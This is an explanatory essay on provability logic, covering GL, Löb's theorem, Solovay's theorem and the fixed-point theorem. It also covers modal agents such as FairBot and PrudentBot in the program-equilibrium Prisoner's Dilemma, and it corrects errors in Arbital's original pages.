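# Arbital's introduction to provability logic and its use in reasoning about agents

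## What are Arbital's pages on provability logic, and what does Löb's theorem say?

Provability logic studies what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Its standard form is GL, named after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb. GL adds a box symbol to propositional logic, where □A means "A is provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* places the start of serious work on the subject in the early 1970s, but it builds on two older results about self-reference, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 and Löb's theorem of 1955.

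In 2016 the website Arbital published a short set of pages on GL and these theorems. Arbital was meant to be a better Wikipedia, with each page explaining a single concept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had the idea. Alexei Andreev, who began coding the site in January 2015, recounts its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). The founders most wanted to explain AI safety, but they doubted that a site about AI safety alone would win general acceptance, so around April 2016 they turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics. At the peak of that effort, about a dozen people regularly wrote a few pages a week. There were never enough writers. The team switched to software for online debate, and the project ended in 2017. On 20 February 2025 RobertM, a developer at the discussion site LessWrong, and three colleagues announced there that they had worked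 with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong.

The logic pages date from Arbital's mathematical phase. LessWrong's copy of the GL page, *Provability logic*, lists Jaime Sevilla Molina as its last editor, on 26 July 2016. Sevilla Molina also wrote the page on fixed points that month, and the one that connects Löb's theorem with Gödel's.

Arbital's *Provability logic* page gives the axioms of the logic GL, a way of testing formulas, and a theorem about self-referential sentences. All of this is about arithmetic, and the page doesn't mention agents. Neighbouring pages do. A page on "modal combat" deals with programs that play a game while reading each other's code, and a passage beside the fixed-point text on LessWrong points to a MIRI paper that models such programs in GL. LessWrong's *Löb's theorem* also opens with a preface about agents, a later addition that is absent from the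 older text of Arbital's *Löb's theorem*. Patrick LaVictoire explained MIRI's interest in the theorem in a 2015 report. In the introduction, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, LaVictoire writes that the theorem shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about.

### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can check. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The relevant system here is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard one for the natural numbers. Its axioms define how "the next number", addition and multiplication behave, and they include induction: if 0 has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for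 each property that a formula of arithmetic can express, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that recognising them is a routine mechanical task. The symbol ⊥ stands for a plainly false sentence such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent if it does not prove ⊥.

The formulas of PA are only about numbers, so Gödel represented proofs as numbers by giving every formula and every list of formulas a code number. "The number p codes a proof of the sentence with code x" is then a relation between two numbers. A computer could check it for any given pair, and it can be written as a formula of arithmetic, Proof(p, x). The provability predicate is the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)", and □A is short for that formula with A's code in place of x. So □A means that some number codes a proof of A. The sentence ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA in arithmetic,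 since it means that no number codes a proof of ⊥.

It is worth keeping "PA proves A" apart from □A. The former is a fact about PA; the latter is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove. Three derivability conditions connect them:

- **D1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **D2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because any proof of A has a specific code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of A. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as a last line gives a proof of B. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out within PA, which would take about a dozen tedious pages to write in full, according to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. D1 applies only to sentences that PA proves, so it does not give A → □A, which PA cannot prove for every A.

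A formula that is true of every number also meets all three conditions, as LessWrong's *provability predicate* notes, so the conditions do not uniquely define provability. Together with one more tool, they are still enough to prove Löb's theorem.

That tool is the diagonal lemma. For any property C that a formula of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B ↔ the code of B has property C". To construct B, let s(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by taking the formula with code n, which has a gap in it, and filling the gap with n. Let D be the formula "s(_) has property C", let d be D's code, and let B be D with d in the gap. Then B amounts to "s(d) has property C", and s(d) is the code of B. The construction isn't circular, because B contains only a description of a number, which turns out to be B's own code.

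### Löb's theorem

With C as "is not provable", the lemma yields Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability and which a consistent PA does not prove. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability. Does PA prove it? There is no obvious way to tell. Löb's answer three years later covered far more than H:

> **Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

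PA proves □H → H by the choice of H, so PA proves H.

Arbital introduces the proof through a joke, which LessWrong's copy preserves. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then I am Santa Claus". Suppose that S is provable. Combining the proof of S with S itself gives a proof of "I am Santa Claus". What is provable is true, so I am Santa Claus. This argument shows that if S is provable, then I am Santa Claus. That is what S states, so the argument proves S. S is therefore provable, and repeating the same steps without the supposition leads to the conclusion that I am Santa Claus.

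Arbital's page says the mistake is to assume that what is provable is true, and uses nonstandard numbers to explain why. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of structures with extra elements larger than every ordinary number. One of these elements can satisfy Proof(p, x) without coding a genuine finite proof, so □A can hold in such a structure where A fails. PA proves only what holds in all the structures that satisfy its axioms, so it cannot in general prove □A → A.

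That is right, but a reader could come away thinking that the step is false. It isn't: whatever PA proves really is true of the ordinary numbers. Someone standing outside PA may take the step with a good conscience, and the joke then breaks down a line later. The argument does establish S. It does so with the help of an assumption that PA lacks, however, which means that it is no proof in PA, and "S is provable" no longer follows. (If ⊥ stands in for Santa Claus, S is just Gödel's sentence again, true and unprovable.)

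Löb's theorem says that if PA proves □A → A for a particular sentence A, then PA proves A. Under this assumption, which supplies the step missing from the joke, each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → A), for some sentence ψ, by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □A), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
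6. □ψ → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → A, from line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
8. ψ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only once, at line 7, and the lines before it hold for any A. Löb also showed that PA can prove a version of the theorem about itself, □(□A → A) → □A. This is the axiom that distinguishes GL from other modal logics.

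Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. So by Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves ⊥. A consistent PA therefore does not prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Sevilla Molina's *Gödel II and Löb's theorem* gives this derivation but omits a step. If PA proves □A → A, then by contraposition PA + ¬A (PA with the extra axiom ¬A) proves ¬□A. Sevilla Molina then applies Gödel's theorem to PA + ¬A, but the theorem concerns what a system proves about its own consistency, and □ still means provability in PA. The missing step is that PA fails to prove A exactly when PA + ¬A is consistent, and that PA can prove this equivalence. PA + ¬A therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem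 it is inconsistent, which means that PA proves A.

### The problem of self-trust

The reflection principle for A is the sentence □A → A, which means that if the system proves A, then A is true. Anyone who accepts PA accepts all of these principles, and Arbital remarks that it would be nice if PA proved them too, but that PA "suffers from a problem of self-trust". By Löb's theorem, PA proves the reflection principle for A only when it already proves A. In that case the principle adds nothing, because □A → A follows immediately from A.

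Arbital states this consequence only for false sentences, but it also holds for true sentences that PA does not prove. For example, ¬□⊥ is true but PA does not prove it, so by Löb's theorem PA does not prove the reflection principle for it.

Sevilla Molina's companion page, *Löb's theorem and computer programs*, describes a program called ProofSeeker that checks the numbers one at a time and halts if it finds one that codes a proof of X. The reflection principle becomes "if ProofSeeker halts on X, then X is true". When ProofSeeker searches for a proof of this principle, it halts if PA proves X and otherwise runs for ever. The page wrongly adds that writing the principle down takes a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. The principle refers to X and to a search for proofs of X, but not to itself. Self-reference enters only in the proof of Löb's theorem, through ψ.

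Arbital claims that the missing sentences would "increase massively our confidence" in PA. This seems doubtful, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency and every reflection principle. A proof of these sentences within PA would therefore be no evidence that PA is trustworthy, a point *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* makes about consistency. The lack of self-trust matters to a reasoner who already relies on PA and wants to infer A from "PA proves A" without having the proof. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* suggests in an aside that this may be an issue for AIs that modify themselves, and MIRI calls the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

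### What a consistency axiom buys

An obvious remedy is to add the missing consistency statement as an axiom. Let PA+0 be PA itself, let PA+1 be PA with the new axiom ¬□⊥, let PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If the axioms of PA are true, so are those of every PA+n. Gödel's theorem applies to each of these systems, so none proves its own consistency, but each proves the consistency of the ones before it. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so ¬□□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA+1. In general, PA+n is equivalent to PA with the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ is n boxes in a row.

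PA+1 does prove □A → A when A has the form "every number has this property" and a calculation can check the property for any given number. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" has this form. To see why, argue in PA+1, and suppose that PA proves A but A is false. Then some number lacks the property. The calculation that shows this is itself a proof in PA, so PA also proves ¬A. This contradicts the axiom ¬□⊥, so A is true. The step from "there is a counterexample" to "PA proves that there is one" generalises D3. Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues (2014), in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection*, prove a lemma that covers both this result and its converse, so over PA the consistency axiom is equivalent to reflection (□A → A) for statements of this form. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that a system far weaker than PA can already prove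 the equivalence.

The argument fails for statements that a number with some checkable property exists. If PA proved a false one, no calculation would contradict it, because refuting it would require checking every number. Even a consistent system can therefore prove a false statement of this kind. For example, PA with the false axiom □⊥ is consistent, but it proves that a proof of 0 = 1 exists. If it were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

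For PA+1, the counterexample is the sentence □⊥, whose reflection principle is □□⊥ → □⊥. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so if it proved this principle, it would also prove ¬□□⊥. That would amount to PA+1 proving its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. So PA+1 cannot rule out that PA proves its own inconsistency. PA+2 can rule this out, but it does not prove the reflection principle for □□⊥. In general, PA+n does not prove PA's reflection principle for the simple existence statement □ⁿ⊥.

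Full reflection is thus much stronger than any number of these axioms. Cordón–Franco and colleagues cite a 1968 result by Kreisel and Levy about Primitive Recursive Arithmetic, a weak system often taken to capture Hilbert's finitist mathematics. Adding a slightly more general reflection principle for that system, one that allows formulas with variables, produces exactly PA, with all of its induction. Trust in existence statements corresponds to a more demanding kind of consistency, which requires PA to remain consistent when any true statement of the "every number" form is added to its axioms.

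## How does the logic GL settle what self-referential sentences amount to?

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin's to its own provability. These equivalences are not very informative, because the sentence appears on both sides. In GL, we can treat each equivalence as an equation and solve it for the sentence. A large class of these equations have exactly one solution, which contains no self-reference. In the simplest cases, a small table of truth values is enough to find it.

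### Axioms and rules

A formula of GL consists of letters (p, q and so on), ⊥, the usual connectives and the box. Arbital lists three kinds of axiom:

- every tautology of propositional logic;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), the distribution axiom;
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom.

There are two rules. Modus ponens infers B from A → B and A, and necessitation infers □A once A is a theorem.

Necessitation corresponds to the derivability condition D1 and distribution to D2. GL does not need D3, □A → □□A, as a separate axiom because it follows from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the trick, which is to apply Löb's axiom to the formula C = A ∧ □A. Since □C implies □A, A implies □C → C. By necessitation and distribution, □A then implies □(□C → C). By Löb's axiom, this implies □C, which implies □□A.

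One Arbital exercise asks the reader to prove □⊥ ↔ □◇p, where ◇p is short for ¬□¬p and means that PA does not refute p. From left to right, ⊥ → ◇p is a tautology, so necessitation and distribution give □⊥ → □◇p. For the other direction, the tautology ⊥ → ¬p gives □⊥ → □¬p, and by contraposition ◇p → ¬□⊥. So □◇p implies □¬□⊥. Since ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, □¬□⊥ implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom for ⊥.

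(Arbital's solution begins with a plan to derive the whole equivalence from ⊥ ↔ ◇p. That cannot work, since GL does not prove ◇p → ⊥, and halfway through the solution changes course.)

The letter p can stand for any sentence, so if PA proves that even one particular sentence is unprovable in PA, then PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, a reasoner confined to PA can never establish that a search for a proof in PA will fail.

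### Worlds and ranks

Derivations like these are hard to find, and failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. Kripke models give a better way to test whether GL proves a formula. A Kripke model has a set of worlds, a relation that fixes which worlds each world sees, and a truth value for every letter at every world. The connectives work as usual within each world, and □A holds at a world when A holds at every world it sees. The models for GL are finite, transitive (if w sees x and x sees y, then w sees y) and irreflexive (no world sees itself). Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every such model. Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke found the result independently.

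In these models, every chain of worlds is finite. The rank of a world is the length of the longest chain that starts from it, so a world that sees no worlds has rank 0. Every boxed formula holds at such a world, even □⊥, because it sees no world where the formula inside the box could fail. A single world of rank 0 therefore shows that GL does not prove ¬□⊥. If p is false there, it also shows that GL does not prove □p → p.

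Arbital shows by contradiction that Löb's axiom holds in these models. Suppose it fails somewhere, and let w be a world of lowest rank where it fails. Then □(□A → A) holds at w but □A does not.

1. Since □A fails at w, w sees a world x where A is false.
2. □A → A holds at every world w sees, including x, so □A is false at x as well.
3. x has a lower rank than w, so Löb's axiom holds at x. Since □A is false there, so is □(□A → A).
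4. So x sees a world y where □A → A is false.
5. By transitivity w sees y, which contradicts the assumption that □(□A → A) holds at w.

Without the ban on worlds that see themselves, □(□A → A) → □A could fail. If a model has a single world that sees only itself, and A is false there, then □A is also false, which makes □A → A true. So □(□A → A) holds while □A does not.

The models also make GL decidable. If GL does not prove a formula, the formula fails in some tree of worlds whose depth is limited by the formula's length, and a program can search all such trees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the search needs memory that grows only polynomially with the formula's length. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable within such a limit.

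Formulas without sentence letters are easier to decide, and Arbital notes that an algorithm can do it in polynomial time. A world of rank n has access to worlds of every lower rank and no others, so the truth value of such a formula depends only on the rank. A single chain of worlds can therefore replace all the trees. For example, □ⁿ⊥ holds exactly at the ranks below n.

### Solovay's theorem

So far GL is only a formal system with a box symbol. A theorem that Robert Solovay published in 1976 links it to arithmetic. A realization assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each letter and translates the box as PA's provability predicate.

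> **Solovay's theorem.** GL proves A if and only if PA proves the translation of A under every realization.

If GL proves A, then PA proves every translation of A, because PA proves the translation of each axiom and obeys both rules. For the converse, suppose that GL does not prove A. Then A is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds, and Solovay imitates this tree within arithmetic. In outline, he defines a function that starts just below the root and steps up to a world only when it reaches a proof in PA that it will not stay there for good. The definition refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. For each world w, "the function ends up at w" is a sentence of arithmetic, and PA proves enough about these sentences to reproduce how the box behaves in the tree. Solovay translates each letter as the statement that the function ends up at one of the worlds where the letter is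 true. PA does not prove the resulting translation of A.

*Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) proves the same theorem without Kripke models. It treats the search for a proof as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If there is no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy in the form of a finite tree, which the paper embeds in arithmetic. The method also covers a related logic that no class of Kripke models fits.

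Solovay's theorem lets us prove facts about PA using small diagrams of worlds. If a world sees two others, with p true at one and false at the other, then □p ∨ □¬p fails at the first world, so there is a sentence of arithmetic that PA neither proves nor refutes. But for each non-theorem of GL, the theorem only guarantees that some realization is unprovable in PA. For example, GL does not prove □p → p, yet PA proves it when p is 0 = 0. A stronger version, the uniform completeness theorem, gives a single realization that makes every non-theorem of GL unprovable in PA.

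GL is decidable, although no program can tell for every sentence of arithmetic whether PA proves it. This is possible because GL covers only how boxes and connectives combine, and its sentence letters leave out everything else about numbers. Arbital adds that provability logic with quantifiers is undecidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a stronger result, proved by Vardanyan in 1986, that no algorithm can even list the valid formulas of the quantified logic, so it has no computable set of axioms.

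Much of this now has machine-checked proofs. Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2021), in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic*, verified the match between GL and its Kripke models in the proof assistant HOL Light. They added a decision procedure in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022). The arithmetical side took longer. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, present a proof of Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, completed on 6 April 2025 and the first they know of. They take □A → □□A as an axiom rather than deriving it, which they call "a tedious puzzle". They list the uniform version of the theorem as unfinished.

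### Solving for p

A formula φ(p) is modalized in p when every p in it stands inside a box. Both ¬□p and □p qualify, and p ∧ □p does not. With ⊡A as shorthand for A ∧ □A, the central result is this:

> **Fixed point theorem.** If φ(p) is modalized in p, then there is a formula H, containing only letters of φ other than p, such that GL proves ⊡(p ↔ φ(p)) ↔ ⊡(p ↔ H).

H is the fixed point of φ. It satisfies H ↔ φ(H), and any other formula that does so is provably equivalent to H. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found this fixed point theorem independently in the mid-1970s. *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) dates de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974. Saitou and Noguchi have checked the theorem in Lean, including the uniqueness of the fixed point.

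The reason the theorem holds is easiest to see in a Kripke model. If φ(p) is modalized, its truth value at a world depends only on the values of p at the worlds accessible from it. A world of rank 0 has no accessible worlds, so the equation p ↔ φ(p) fixes the value of p there. The values at rank 0 then fix those at rank 1, and so on upwards. If two solutions differed, there would be a world of lowest rank where they disagreed. But they would agree at every world accessible from it, so the equation would give them the same value at that world too. In *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic*, Van Benthem compares this with definition by recursion in set theory.

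Van Benthem finds it more striking that the solution can be written in the same modal language as the equation. This can fail in other languages. He credits de Jongh with an example in which the box is replaced by "at most of the worlds seen" and the equation makes p true at a world when p is false at most of the worlds it sees. On the chain of natural numbers, where each number sees the smaller ones, p is true at exactly the odd numbers, but van Benthem notes that the new language has no formula for "odd".

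When p is the only letter, the upward calculation becomes a table with one row for each rank. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* works out Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, this way. At rank 0, □p is true, so p is false. At every later rank, □p is false because p is false at rank 0, so p is true. The last column below adds a sentence equivalent to its own refutability.

| Rank | p ↔ ¬□p | p ↔ □p | p ↔ □¬p |
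|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true |
| 1 | true | true | false |
| 2 and above | true | true | false |
| Fixed point | ¬□⊥ | ⊤ | □⊥ |

Gödel's sentence is thus equivalent to the consistency of PA, whatever coding or construction produced it. Arbital gets from GL to this fact by appealing to the truth of everything PA proves, but there is no need to. PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so by D1 it proves ⊡(G ↔ ¬□G), and the theorem gives G ↔ ¬□⊥ directly. Henkin's sentence amounts to ⊤, which is Löb's answer to Henkin again. (The same equation decides how FairBot, a program that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will, fares against a copy of itself.)

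If φ has n boxes, the table needs rows only up to rank n. As the rank rises, a boxed formula can change from true to false but never back, because a world of higher rank sees more worlds. Every other value in a row depends on the boxed formulas in that row, so once two successive rows agree on all of these, the later rows agree too. There are therefore at most n changes, and p is constant from rank n onwards. Arbital leaves this proof as "coming soon" and wrongly gives the bound as fewer than n exceptional ranks, when it should be at most n. For example, ¬□p has one box and one exceptional rank.

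Arbital's step from a table to a formula also contains an error. The sentence that is true only at rank n is □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥, since the first half limits the rank to n or less and the second requires at least n. Arbital omits the negation and gives □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □ⁿ⊥, which holds at all the ranks below n and not at n itself. The same omission occurs in the Gödel example, which equates □⊥ ∧ □⁰⊥ with ¬□⊥. Since □⁰⊥ is ⊥, the left side is a contradiction. The correct expression is ¬(□⊥ ∧ ¬⊥), which simplifies to ¬□⊥, so Arbital's final answer is right.

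Tables also distinguish truth from provability. PA proves a letterless sentence exactly when the sentence holds at every rank, while the sentence is true of arithmetic when it holds at all sufficiently high ranks. This is because every letterless sentence is equivalent to a combination of the sentences □ⁿ⊥. Each □ⁿ⊥ is false of the ordinary numbers, since PA proves nothing false, and it is also false at every rank from n up, so a letterless sentence has the same truth value in arithmetic as at all sufficiently high ranks. For example, ¬□⊥ fails only at rank 0, so it is true but unprovable in PA, while □⊥ is false. The condition for provability in PA+n lies between those for provability in PA and truth. PA+n amounts to PA with the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, so it proves a letterless sentence exactly when the sentence holds at every rank from n up.

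All of this concerns provability by a proof of any length. Saitou and Noguchi also verify a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, one equivalent to "no proof of this sentence has a code number below N", for a suitably defined N. PA proves this sentence, but only by proofs whose codes are N or larger. GL has no notation for the size of a proof, so it cannot distinguish such cases.

### Equations with other letters

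If φ contains letters other than p, worlds of the same rank can differ, so rank alone no longer determines which sentences are true at a world. Arbital gives a method that works on the formula itself. Write φ(p) as B(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)), so that p occurs only inside the displayed boxes. For each i, replace □Dᵢ(p) by ⊤ and solve the remaining equation, which has one fewer box. Call its solution Hᵢ. The fixed point of φ is then B(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

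The equation p ↔ ¬□(q → p) has one box. Replacing that box by ⊤ leaves ¬⊤, so H₁ is ⊥. Substituting ⊥ for p inside the box then gives ¬□(q → ⊥), or ¬□¬q. A sentence equivalent to "PA does not prove that q implies this sentence" therefore amounts to the consistency of PA + q. To check this by hand, one can substitute ¬□¬q for p in the equation, remove the outer negations and take the contrapositive inside the box. The result is □¬q ↔ □(□¬q → ¬q). Its left-to-right direction is easy, and its right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom for ¬q.

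The method also identifies the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, where ψ ↔ (□ψ → A). Replacing □ψ with ⊤ on the right-hand side gives ⊤ → A, which is equivalent to A. Substituting □A for □ψ then gives the solution, □A → A. The Santa Claus sentence is therefore equivalent to the reflection principle for "I am Santa Claus".

Arbital refers to a textbook for the proof that the method gives the right answer, but van Benthem gives a short one, adapted from work by Reidhaar-Olson. Let H be the true solution. It is enough to show that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Dᵢ(H) always have the same truth value. If □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) holds at a world, then by transitivity it also holds at every world seen from there. Replacing it by ⊤ therefore made no difference at these worlds, so Hᵢ solves the original equation there and agrees with H, which means □Dᵢ(H) holds at the first world too. If □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) fails at a world, choose a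 world of lowest rank where it fails, from among that world and those it sees. Hᵢ agrees with H at every world seen from this lowest world, so □Dᵢ(H) fails at the lowest world too. It must then also fail at the original world, because otherwise transitivity would make it hold at the lowest one.

Several equations can be solved together, one letter at a time, by substituting each solution into the remaining equations. Two programs that reason about each other produce a pair of such equations. Arbital requires each formula to be modalized only in the last letter, but each must be modalized in all the letters being solved for. Otherwise p₁ ↔ p₁ would qualify, and every sentence satisfies it.

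### Which equations have a fixed point?

A formula φ(p) has a fixed point if it is modalized in p. Arbital adds that it is "an open problem to determine a necessary condition", and LessWrong's copy, *fixed point theorem provability logic*, still includes that sentence. It was already misleading in 2016, because *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) records a theorem by Albert Visser that covers many formulas with p outside a box. If every such p is positive, meaning roughly that it is not under a negation, then some H satisfies H ↔ φ(H), though there may be others.

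Visser's theorem comes from comparing GL with the modal μ-calculus, a language with extra operators for the least and greatest solutions of equations in which p is positive. Ordinarily these operators can express things that boxes alone can't, such as that every chain of worlds comes to an end. Alberucci and Facchini (2009), in *On Modal µ-Calculus and Gödel-Löb Logic*, proved that they add no expressive power over GL, because two rounds of substitution reach the solution, which is an ordinary modal formula. They extended this to modalized formulas in which p need not be positive, which gave them a new proof of the fixed point theorem. Papafilippou and Fernández-Duque, in *Exponential Lower Bounds on Definable Fixed Points*, show that the μ-calculus can still be exponentially more concise, and they derive a lower bound on the size of fixed points in GL.

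Arbital's definition of a fixed point requires it to be the only solution. Let α(p) be φ(p) with each p outside a box replaced by ⊤, and let β(p) be φ(p) with each such p replaced by ⊥. Both are modalized. At any world, the equation p ↔ φ(p) allows p to be true exactly when α is true, and allows p to be false exactly when β is false. So there is exactly one choice for p when α and β have the same truth value. Let H be the fixed point of α. Then φ has a unique fixed point if and only if GL proves α(H) ↔ β(H), which a program can check. The equation p ↔ p doesn't meet this condition because α is ⊤ and β is ⊥.

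The question is much harder with quantifiers. The straightforward quantified version of GL lacks the fixed point property, and *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) notes that no necessary and sufficient condition was known for a formula to have a fixed point in this version. It proves a sufficient condition for formulas built with connectives from a class called Σ-formulas.

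## How can programs that read each other's code use proofs to cooperate?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other does. Standard game theory therefore predicts mutual defection in a single game, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

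The prediction changes if the players are programs that receive each other's source code before they choose. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which dates from the 1980s. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each, and any other program gets at most 1 against CliqueBot. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if the code of one contains even a single extra comment.

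A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced simulation with proof. The work came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013.

### Modal agents

Let M(x) be the sentence "M cooperates with x". M is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents N₁, …, Nₙ and a formula φ, with every letter inside a box, such that PA proves the following for every opponent x:

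M(x) ↔ φ(x(M), x(N₁), …, x(Nₙ))

M's choice depends only on what PA proves about how x treats M and a few other agents. An agent that refers to no others has level 0, one that refers to agents of level 0 has level 1, and so on. M cooperates with x if the sentence M(x) is true of the ordinary numbers.

If PA proves that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent. A match between two modal agents can be written as a set of equations and solved with a rank table, where the outcome is the value at all sufficiently high ranks. The two simplest agents ignore their opponent. CooperateBot (CB), defined by CB(x) ↔ ⊤, always cooperates, and DefectBot (DB), defined by DB(x) ↔ ⊥, always defects.

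### FairBot

FairBot (FB) cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it:

FB(x) ↔ □x(FB)

PA proves nothing false, so FairBot is unexploitable, and no opponent can get more than 2 points against it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB) holds. This makes FB(FB) a Henkin sentence, so PA proves it and both copies cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft.

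The argument does not depend on the programs being copies. Take two FairBots written in different languages, and let A and B be the sentences that the first cooperates with the second and the second with the first. Barasz and colleagues call the resulting pattern a "Löbian circle". Each line is a theorem of PA:

1. A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, by the definition of FairBot.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), by distribution.
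3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

The two FairBots can still cooperate if they search for proofs in different systems, as long as PA can verify that both systems prove everything PA proves. One could use PA+1 and the other PA with the false axiom □⊥, although these systems contradict each other. But the second FairBot could then be exploited. An opponent that cooperates if and only if □⊥ is true will defect, but PA with the axiom □⊥ proves that it cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates with it.

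Against DefectBot, FB(DB) ↔ □⊥. This is false, so FairBot defects, but only PA+1 can prove that it does. Against CooperateBot, FairBot cooperates and gives up a point it could have safely gained by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against calling this decent rather than wasteful, because the world is full of things that fit the description of CooperateBot, such as a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

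No agent of level 0 can do better. Suppose such an agent M, with formula φ, achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. Then PA proves M(FB), and therefore also □M(FB), which is FairBot's condition for cooperating. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with M, just as it proves that CooperateBot does, and φ gives the same answer for both. To tell them apart, M's formula would have to depend on how its opponent treats a third party.

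### PrudentBot

PrudentBot (PB) uses DefectBot as the third party:

PB(x) ↔ □[x(PB) ∧ (¬□⊥ → ¬x(DB))]

It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Its four basic matches have the following results.

| Opponent | PrudentBot cooperates if | Opponent cooperates if | Points (PrudentBot first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | □□⊥ (false) | ⊤ | 3, 0 |
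| DefectBot | □⊥ (false) | ⊥ | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | ⊤ | ⊤ | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | ⊤ | ⊤ | 2, 2 |

For CooperateBot, x(PB) and x(DB) are both ⊤, so the bracket reduces to ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. The outer box makes this □□⊥. For DefectBot, x(PB) is ⊥, so the bracket is ⊥. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥, so the second half of the bracket becomes ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, a tautology. This leaves PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB), which forms a Löbian circle with FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥, so when it plays against itself, the second half is again a tautology and a Henkin sentence remains.

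The second condition needs the stronger system because PA cannot prove that FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. Such a proof would amount to PA proving its own consistency. A PrudentBot that used PA for both conditions would therefore defect against FairBot and against itself.

Arbital's *Modal combat* describes PrudentBot correctly in words, but its formula omits the inner brackets: □[x(PB) ∧ ¬□⊥ → ¬x(DB)]. By the usual convention, ∧ binds more tightly than →, so this means □[(x(PB) ∧ ¬□⊥) → ¬x(DB)]. Against DefectBot, x(PB) is ⊥ and the implication is trivially true, so the agent defined by this formula cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0 points.

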